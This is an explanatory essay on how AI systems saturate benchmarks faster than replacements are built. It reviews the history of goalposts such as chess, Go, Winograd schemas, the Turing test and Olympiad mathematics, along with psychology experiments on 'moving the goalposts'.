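# Can fixed benchmarks keep track of fast AI progress?

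## What does it mean to say that AI progress is too fast for its goalposts?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and some safety rules also use them. "Goalpost" is a broader term for any ability, test or score that people name in advance as the sign that machines have reached some level of capability. Beating the world chess champion was once a goalpost, and so was passing for human in a typed conversation. Machines have since done both, without much agreement that this made them intelligent. The newer goalposts are mostly benchmark scores, which have a different problem because the best systems reach the top of the scale, sometimes within months, and the scores then no longer distinguish between them.

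Saying that AI progress is too fast for its goalposts means that AI systems now saturate benchmarks faster than people can create new ones.

### From a task to a score

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a test that used a piece of IKEA furniture. At a staff offsite, the team laid out and labelled its parts, then gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked them to name the step in which each part is first used. The top models scored around 40%.

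A benchmark needs a rule for turning answers into a score. The obvious rule here gives one point for each part matched to the right step and divides the total by the number of parts, so with 20 parts (an invented figure), eight correct answers score 40%. Many benchmarks work this way on a larger scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 benchmarks, most of which have between a few dozen and several hundred thousand items.

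A score of 40% means little without a human baseline, which is the measured score of people on the same tasks. This baseline is often the weakest part of a benchmark. Epoch AI's staff admit that they have no strong baseline for the furniture tasks, only light experiments which suggest that a person needs well under half an hour. That time estimate doesn't show how many parts people get right.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small games that come without instructions, has a more careful baseline. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, ten people play each game for the first time, and the designers take the second-best of the ten as the reference. The score for a level is then

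(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap at 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine needed 100, the machine gets 1%, even though it finished the level. Now suppose the designers had chosen a more typical player, who needed 20 actions. The same play by the same machine would earn 4%. So "human level" depends a good deal on which human, and a goalpost placed there inherits the choice.

The furniture task would be a static benchmark if Epoch AI kept the same parts, manual and answer key for every later model. Scores on a static benchmark can be compared from year to year because they refer to the same tasks, but developers can practise on those tasks, or very similar ones, for as long as they stay in use. The makers of a dynamic benchmark renew its tasks as systems improve, which here would mean buying different furniture every few months. Scores would then be comparable over time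 only if someone showed that the new tasks were as hard as the old ones.

### Withdrawal and replacement

People use the phrase "moving the goalposts" for two quite different acts, which it helps to call withdrawal and replacement.

Withdrawal happens when people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence after a machine acquires it. Writers on AI call this the AI effect, and chess is the standard example. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess served as a stand-in for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which chess suddenly mattered less. The Turing test followed the same pattern. A judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, the result barely made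 the news.

Contracts can depend on these goalposts. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The panel will need a criterion that people don't drop as soon as a machine meets it.

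Optimists about AI are also accused of moving the goalposts, in their case by bringing them closer. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this claim depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. The two sides disagree about what good performance is evidence of, and a more precise test would not by itself settle that.

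Benchmarks are replaced when they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. For years, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was a standard measure of language models. Since 2024, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, frontier models (the most capable at a given date) have all scored between 88% and 93% on it. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest legitimate score is about 93%, and the remaining differences between models could be random noise. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

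Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, then helped to build a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), its makers tried every candidate question on leading AI systems and threw out any that a model answered correctly. The 2,500 questions that remained were therefore just beyond the models of the day. Early scores were in single figures, while frontier models were already near the top of MMLU. The lower scores reflected the change of test, not a decline in the models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that each replacement benchmark breaks the trend line in this way, because scores on the harder test are not comparable with scores on the old one.

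Replacement means getting a new instrument because the old one can no longer measure what is needed, as when a doctor buys a scale with a longer range. Withdrawal means changing one's mind about what a result shows, as when the doctor decides that weight was never much of a sign of health. Either can happen without the other. Few people now treat strong chess as a sign of general intelligence, yet chess ratings still rank programs. Someone may also be convinced that MMLU tests real knowledge and still need another exam to compare this year's models.

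Saturation is also different from reaching the human baseline. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another, in which case the benchmark still works. Saturation is not a defect in itself, since many systems at the ceiling of a sound test may simply have mastered the task.

People confuse withdrawal with replacement partly because of how researchers name their tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, then finds a door marked "Everything Else" leading outside. The paper argues that researchers present benchmarks as measures of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" when any benchmark is specific, finite and tied to its context. Once a machine tops a test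 named for understanding, a critic who says "this isn't understanding" appears to be withdrawing a criterion, but often means only that the test never covered everything its name implied.

### The argument in steps

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that scores for the AI company Anthropic's models had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Naam disputes this picture of rapid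 progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that AI systems doing real work inside OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply.

Two quantities matter for what follows. Benchmark lifetime is the time from a benchmark's release to its saturation. Lead time is the time people need to design, check and agree on a new benchmark or threshold. With these, the worry comes out as a short argument. It is a reconstruction, since those who voice the worry seldom set it out in steps:

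1. Regulators, companies and forecasters fix thresholds in advance: they name a test and a score now, and apply them to systems that do not exist yet.
2. Benchmark lifetimes are shrinking.
3. The lead time for a valid replacement is not shrinking as fast.
4. So a time comes when no valid threshold is in force, because the old test has saturated and its successor is not ready.

A good reason to fix thresholds in advance is that a limit a company chooses after seeing the score restrains nobody. But Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that regulatory processes require stable measuring tools, while benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models over time. The section "What happens to safety limits and forecasts that depend on fixed scores?" covers how much depends on such thresholds. Fixing thresholds also assumes that people will stand by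 them when a machine meets them, which is the subject of "Which abilities counted as signs of intelligence before machines had them?" and "Is it a mistake to change the criterion once a machine meets it?".

The claim about lifetimes can be checked against data, which "Are benchmarks being exhausted faster than they used to be?" does. "Why does a fixed test stop measuring a system that keeps improving?" covers the mechanism, and "Can harder, renewed or open-ended tests keep up?" covers lead time. The word "valid" matters more than it seems to, because little is lost when a test saturates if it never measured the ability. The conclusion therefore also depends on "Does a top score show that the ability has been acquired?"

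In a hypothetical example, a single team starts building each benchmark's successor the day it releases the current one. Each benchmark lasts half as long as the one before, but the time needed to build the next one falls by only a month.

| Benchmark | Lifetime (months) | Lead time for its successor (months) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 12 | 24 months of overlap |
| B | 18 | 11 | 7 months of overlap |
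| C | 9 | 10 | 1 month with no working test |
| D | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 months with no working test |

By benchmark D, the team has a working test only half the time. But someone who checked only whether a good test currently existed would have noticed no problem until C ran out.

The table also shows two gaps in the reasoning. First, benchmark lifetimes have to fall below lead times, and they can fall faster than lead times without ever doing so. If lifetimes settled at a year and lead times at six months, the premises could have been true for a long while, but the conclusion would never come true. Second, the argument assumes that only one team builds tests. If two teams alternated, each taking ten months per test, a new test would appear every five months, which is ample for benchmark C with its nine-month life. On these assumptions, the problem is a shortage of money and staff.

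Adding more teams cannot fix a harder version of this problem. Builders choose the difficulty of their tasks near the start of a project, and AI systems keep improving while the test is being built. Say a team sets its tasks at a level that the best systems will reach in 15 months. If the test takes 10 months to build, it will be useful for 5 months after release. If it takes 15 months, it will already be out of date at release, and so will the test of every other team with the same foresight and schedule. Something similar happened with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and from trial runs, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, one of its developers, says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that he meant it to be really hard, but that systems had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was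 released.

The argument depends on lead times for new benchmarks staying long, and it is unclear whether they must. Epoch AI calls the old recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. That recipe called for text-only, easily graded tasks that an expert can do in a few hours and a machine cannot. Builders can still find plenty of hard tasks if they give up any one of those features, but the tests then take more time and money to build. But Adamczewski notes that much of the work can be split among extra staff and that AI tools already help. When pressed for a number, he guessed that the tools double his speed, though he granted that people judge this badly. His colleague Greg Burnham recommends releasing small trial versions quickly and dropping the ones that AI systems solve at once.

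AI may not help with the slowest part of the job, however. Burnham finds that the bottleneck in Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems is coming up with ideas for problems, and he does not think AI systems are much good at finding suitable ones. METR tested something similar by having models design new AI evaluations for its researchers to score. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the engineering may well speed up while choosing what to test stays at a human pace, at least for now. In some settings, agreeing on a test takes even longer. A small test made in a week can be good enough for a newsletter, but nobody would write it into a law on that basis.

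Burnham also questions whether the conclusion would be so bad. He says that a benchmark that systems saturate on the day of its release is disappointing for its makers, but it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact about what AI can do. This is true for someone who wants to know whether a model can write a certain kind of program, because a perfect score answers that question well. But a safety team usually wants evidence that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, and a test that every model passes provides no such evidence.

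## Which abilities counted as signs of intelligence before machines had them?

Writers who say that people drop a criterion for intelligence as soon as a machine meets it usually list tests that machines have passed, starting with chess. The list is weaker evidence than it looks unless we also know how much the people who proposed each test said passing it would show, and whether they, rather than other people, later changed their minds.

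### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They hedged with "seem", but came close to treating success at chess as sufficient proof of intelligence. Simon had predicted a year earlier that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade.

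The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter linked chess even more closely to general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program that could would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledges that this may be hindsight.

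Deep Blue refuted the speculation in May 1997, when it beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. According to Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, it was the first match Kasparov had ever lost. But Hofstadter had changed his mind more than a year before. In February 1996, an earlier version of the machine won the opening game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in a New York Times article on reactions to the game, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a machine can play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. He now ranked music and literature, which he thought required a soul, above chess. In a later magazine profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responds to Deep Blue's very good chess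 with "so what?", because it reveals nothing about how people play.

Simon kept to his criterion, telling the same reporter, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." He argued that the machine did more than calculate, because it recognised useless lines of play and discarded them, as a human player does. He conceded that his forecast had been wrong, and that he had not expected machines to match people through brute-force calculation. Monroe Newborn, an early chess programmer whom Stanford University invited to a symposium on chess and Go that autumn, also argued that programs like Deep Blue think.

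The philosopher John Searle, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, called chess "a trivial game" because the players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. He considered a machine that finds that move no more important than a pocket calculator. Searle had already been arguing against machine thought for years, so his dismissal of chess did not reverse an earlier view.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) admits that a year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After the match, he noticed "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent. He makes the same comparison as Hofstadter but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess because it works differently from us is like denying that an aeroplane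 flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, never treated chess as proof of intelligence. He compared it to Drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. In 1997 he complained that researchers had spent their effort on the equivalent of racing fruit flies, building strong chess programs but learning little about intelligence from them.

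Go then replaced chess as the proposed test, though the people who suggested it differed about what it would show. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in 1996 what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested either Go or a computer that could fill in a tax form without triggering an audit. He plainly didn't think either would settle whether a machine was intelligent. George Johnson made a stronger claim in the New York Times in July 1997, writing that a machine's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing.

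The methods that had worked for chess worked poorly for Go. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write down a reliable rule for judging who was ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge this from records of human games and by playing against itself. Between 2015 and 2017, according to Scientific American, it beat the world's best players. One of them, Lee Sedol, lost by four games to one in March 2016. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. His opinion of the machine rose because it won, the reverse of the AI effect.

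### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque disliked the Turing test because it rewards deception, and in 2011 he proposed a replacement in which a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so Levesque reasoned that a machine would need common sense about objects and containers. He named such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published one in 1972.

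Levesque developed the test with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, who had doubted Hofstadter's forecast. They claimed only that a machine that answered well would very probably be doing something we would call thinking if a person did it.

At a 2016 Winograd Schema contest, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get about half. By 2019, language models trained on enormous amounts of text and then on similar puzzles had passed 90%, close to what people score. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, in which they accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had acquired common sense in general.

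Two of the test's own designers made this withdrawal because a system can solve many of the puzzles by learning which words tend to occur together. Another group had already tried to fix that weakness in 2019 with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar puzzles, filtered to remove those that a model could solve through word associations. The best systems at the time scored between 59% and 79% on it, compared with 94% for people.

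### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" He treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail. McCarthy and Claude Shannon called the game a "strong criterion" in 1956.

Turing also cared about how a machine gained the ability to pass a test. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a 1951 lecture in which he said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but that this would "hardly be considered an adequate proof". He would be much more impressed by a machine that learned by experience. But he said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange that experience so that the machine simply grew into a structure planned beforehand. Gonçalves thinks today's language models come close enough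 to what Turing wanted, because they acquire their abilities through training, although they learn very inefficiently. He also reads the test as a thought experiment that Turing never meant anyone to run with volunteers.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a Turing test run with two groups, 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator had up to five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned. The researchers told the best-performing models to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

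*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) includes a second experiment with 15-minute conversations. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators who cannot tell the human from the machine at all should pick the machine as the human about half the time.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
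|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A result near 50% could also mean that the interrogators weren't trying. The experiment included ELIZA to rule that out, and interrogators usually spotted it. GPT-4.5's rate of 73% is harder to explain this way, because interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

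The persona matters a lot, though. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, even though its instructions told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen attributes this to the difference between being able to appear human and being able to work out how to do so. Someone who accepts Turing's condition about learning could fairly object that the researchers worked this out for the model. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt.

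The interrogators' conversations give a better reason to doubt that the Turing test measures intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, though Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly, and that the two were easier to confuse in 1950 because machines lacked both.

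The same researchers have also made the test harder. In their earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67%, which the researchers called the first robust pass of a two-player Turing test. The three-party version is stricter because the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one witness is human. By 2026 the researchers were suggesting conversations of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy.

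### Olympiad mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school-age mathematicians get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2019 a group of researchers including Daniel Selsam set the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that wins a gold medal and writes its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. They presented this as an exceptionally hard goal for the field, but they did not say that a winning machine would count as intelligent.

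Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 28 points out of 42, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the system took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, enough for gold, from language models that worked in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, but OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's, so OpenAI's score was not official.

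The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time against comparing such results loosely, because a human team given days instead of hours, or allowed to submit the best of many attempts, might go from no medal to gold. Prose proofs also fell outside the original terms of the Grand Challenge, though hardly anyone seems to have discounted the results for that reason. Interest has since shifted to research mathematics, including the unsolved problems that Epoch AI collects.

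| Ability | Who proposed it, and as what | Achieved | What people said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Newell, Shaw and Simon, as near-sufficient proof; Hofstadter, as something that needs general intelligence | 1997 | Simon called it thinking; Hofstadter had withdrawn chess in 1996 |
| Go | Saffo, as an arbitrary next measure; Johnson, as a sign of real intelligence | 2016 | Lee Sedol called AlphaGo creative |
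| Winograd schemas | Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, as strong evidence of thinking | 2019 | Davis and Morgenstern said that machines had won without general common sense |
| Passing for human | Turing, as sufficient, preferably in a machine that learns | 2025 | Turing died in 1954; Jones and Bergen think it measures humanlikeness |
| Olympiad gold | Selsam and colleagues, as a hard goal for the field | 2025 | Interest moved to research problems |

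### The sayings about the AI effect

Most accounts of the AI effect rest on a few quotations, some of which have changed in the retelling. The best known is "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Hofstadter printed in 1979 as Tesler's Theorem. In *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler writes that what he said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version is a joke about AI research, whose successes stop being counted as AI. Tesler's own version is about people who define humanity partly by a supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to deny that anything a machine can do counts as intelligence. He adds that they treat what animals can do the same way.

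Pamela McCorduck's "odd paradox" was that useful AI programs disappeared into whatever field had a use for them, which left AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved. Writers often misapply this phrase too, attaching it to a passage in her history *Machines Who Think* about a chorus of critics who greeted each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Wired in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people say it is just a computation. McCarthy supposedly said that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. This is weaker evidence of his views, because others published the line after he died in 2011.

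These sayings are about two different outcomes. Tesler and Brooks describe people reclassifying an ability as mere computation, as Hofstadter did with chess. McCorduck's paradox and McCarthy's line are about a technique that moves into another field and is no longer called AI, as happened with software that reads printed text or transcribes speech. Dropping the name doesn't necessarily reflect a view about intelligence. For example, after funding collapsed in the periods known as AI winters, researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation.

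None of the sayings covers cases where researchers replace a test with a harder version, as they did with WinoGrande and the three-party Turing test.

### Why the early choices misled

Early researchers assumed that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. Brooks joked that they had defined intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They did not count telling a cup from a chair as a sign of intelligence, because any four-year-old can do it.

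In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that the abilities people took as signs of intelligence were often easier for machines than the ones people took for granted. Computers could play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, but could not see or move around as well as a one-year-old, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement and very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People don't notice how much work seeing takes because the brain does it unconsciously. They notice the effort of chess because they are bad at it by a machine's standards. Searle made a related point when he said that chess is a great game for us only because our minds can't see the solution.

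If Moravec is right, chess was a poor test of machine intelligence. A human grandmaster needs so much memory, judgement and concentration that a person who plays well usually has other mental abilities too, but a machine can play well without them. The people who proposed the test applied a correlation found in humans to machines, which are built quite differently, and nobody could check whether it held for them until a machine could play well.

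The paradox is less useful for choosing which ability to test next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which will be hard for machines. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little attention, so researchers mostly study tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. The record since 1988 partly supports him. Image recognition was supposed to be hard for machines, but by 2015 a vision model had beaten estimated human performance at classifying objects.

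People also make the opposite mistake and credit machines with too much intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, which it did mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Many users became convinced that it understood them, and Weizenbaum was alarmed that such short exposure could mislead "quite normal people". Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Kasparov may have felt something similar in 1996, when Deep Blue offered him a pawn. He describes the offer in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

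In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, ELIZA was judged human 23% of the time. They found that many interrogators chose it because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One doubted that an AI would be so rude. By 2025 people expected machines to be fluent and helpful, and a program that was neither could pass as an irritable person. Turing had remarked in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

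### Did the same people change their minds?

The AI effect is an accusation of inconsistency that applies only to people who accepted a test of intelligence before a machine passed it and rejected it afterwards. Many critics of the Turing test had always rejected it, so the accusation doesn't apply to them.

In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The answers could fool a native speaker, although the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection, imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. It would pass a test of that length, but Block thought it obvious that such a machine has no intelligence of its own. McCarthy and Shannon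 had raised much the same difficulty in 1956, in the text where they called the test a strong criterion.

Block's machine shows that behaviour alone doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It is less of a problem in practice, because the number of conversations it must store grows exponentially with their length. Gonçalves cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that even a memory the size of the known universe would run out in under a minute of conversation. So a machine that lasts five minutes must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This doesn't answer Searle, whose argument applies to any program, however it works. Neither Block nor Searle had to change his standard for intelligence in 2025.

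Of the people named here, Hofstadter most clearly withdrew a criterion after a machine met it. Davis and Morgenstern are a partial case, since they had only ever claimed a high probability. Simon kept his view, Searle and Block had objected from the start, and Lee Sedol changed his mind in the opposite direction. These cases are weak evidence for a law of human psychology, especially because they are not a random sample. Writers looking for the AI effect remember tests that people disowned after machines passed them, and have less reason to mention criteria that their proposers kept or that no machine has met.

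The standard for intelligence can seem to change in public discussion after a machine meets it, even if no individual changes their mind. Before a machine succeeds at a test, the people who talk most about the test tend to be those who think it matters. Afterwards, reporters interview the sceptics. In 1997, McDermott heard many people deny that Deep Blue was intelligent, but he could not have known how many of them had ever thought chess would prove it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after, or ask comparable people to judge the same ability with and without a machine that has it. Psychologists have begun to run such experiments, which are described in "Is it a mistake to change the criterion once a machine meets it?"

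## Is it a mistake to change the criterion once a machine meets it?

Someone who changes a criterion after a machine meets it may be biased, or may have learned that the test was easier than it looked. Experiments can show whether people are generally prone to this bias, but whether a particular change was a mistake depends on the reasons for it.

### What the experiments found

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began discussing the question at Stanford when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. They noticed that people who talked about these victories often seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI could not yet do. They suspected that social identity theory could explain this. According to the theory, people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups, so if machines become a rival group, people may start to define humanity by whatever machines lack.

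Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they began with a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. They expected people to see the other ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. In a survey of 200 people, respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

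About 800 people then took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

The remaining studies tested whether readers were reacting to any text that gives human qualities to something non-human, or had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The effect still appeared after these checks, and in the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

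Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but they did not. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that readers of the AI article rated logic, memory and language as no less essential than other participants did. Logic's rating fell only relative to the ratings of attributes such as humour, which had gone up.

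This is milder than the AI effect as Tesler described it. Participants also rated what is essential to being human, which is a different question from what makes a machine intelligent. A person can consistently think that love is essential to being human but irrelevant to whether a machine is intelligent.

The researchers collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Monin expects the effect to be stronger now, after so much news of AI's achievements. But he and Santoro also ask whether people who use these tools every day still feel threatened by them. If they don't, the effect could have weakened.

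A social-science preprint, *Moving the Goal Posts*, looks for a similar shift in how people judge art. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, contributors to Reddit's art forums and reviewers on Artnet, an art-market website, gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI (the artist's life experience would be one). This comparison can't separate ChatGPT's influence from other changes at the time, and image generators, which matter more to artists, had already spread earlier in 2022. The preprint's experiment avoids this problem. Some participants rated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others rated only human-made sculptures. Those who rated the AI-made sculpture first gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human-made one.

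These participants applied their changed standard to human work too. That makes the change look less like an excuse for dismissing the machine, since people who move the goalposts supposedly hold machines to a special standard.

Neither set of experiments shows that AI researchers or philosophers change their criteria for such reasons. The participants had not committed to a test beforehand and did not see a machine pass one. By contrast, Davis and Morgenstern had designed the Winograd test and knew how language models were beating it. Artnet's reviewers are art professionals, but they were not judging what machines can do. Even an expert who feels threatened by AI may have a sound argument, and critics still have to answer it.

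### When a pass is evidence of general ability

Passing a test is evidence of general ability only if narrow systems would usually fail it. A general system here means one that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, while a narrow one can do only the tested task and very similar ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being general. They expect 95% of general systems to pass a certain test, but only 5% of narrow ones. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be general, and 95 of those would pass. The other 900 would be narrow, and 45 of those would pass. So 95 of the 140 passes would come from general systems, and a pass should raise the estimate from 10% to 68%:

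P(general | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose that researchers discover a trick that lets 90% of narrow systems pass. Then 810 narrow systems would pass alongside the 95 general ones, and the chance that a system that passes is general would be about 10%, nearly the same as before the test. Anyone who lowers their estimate from 68% to 10% for this reason is correcting a mistaken belief about the test, not changing their idea of general intelligence.

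Critics who change the criterion after a machine meets it need independent evidence that a machine can meet it without being intelligent. They had this evidence for chess, because everyone knew that Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory proved that a narrow system can win. They also had it for Winograd schemas, where word associations provided a shortcut. This argument is harder to make about today's language models, because people disagree about whether the models are narrow. A critic who argues that a test must be easy because a model passed it and models aren't intelligent has assumed the conclusion.

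A pass can still give someone some reason to suspect the test if they admitted beforehand that there was a 20% chance of an undiscovered trick.

| What the person believes about narrow systems | Chance that the system is general, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% of them pass | 68% |
| 90% of them pass | 10% |
| Probably 5%, but with a 20% chance that a trick lets 90% pass | 32% |

In the last case, the pass raises the chance that a trick exists from 20% to 62%, because passes are much more common if there is one. So people who trust a test less after a machine beats it are not necessarily irrational. But the same pass also raises the chance that the system is general from 10% to 32%. As long as general systems are more likely to pass than narrow ones, a pass alone can never make it less likely that a system is general. Someone who says that the pass counts for nothing needs a further reason.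 Someone who said beforehand that no trick could work should accept the 68%, unless they can point to something new.

People also revise a criterion when a machine makes them notice something they had always cared about. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 gives an example from a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots. If people can be friends entirely through text, it seems they could be friends with a chatbot in the same way. A student who had made friends online replied that such friends assume they would meet if one of them was travelling nearby, and would feel hurt if the other didn't get in touch. The student had never noticed this assumption until chatbots failed to satisfy it.

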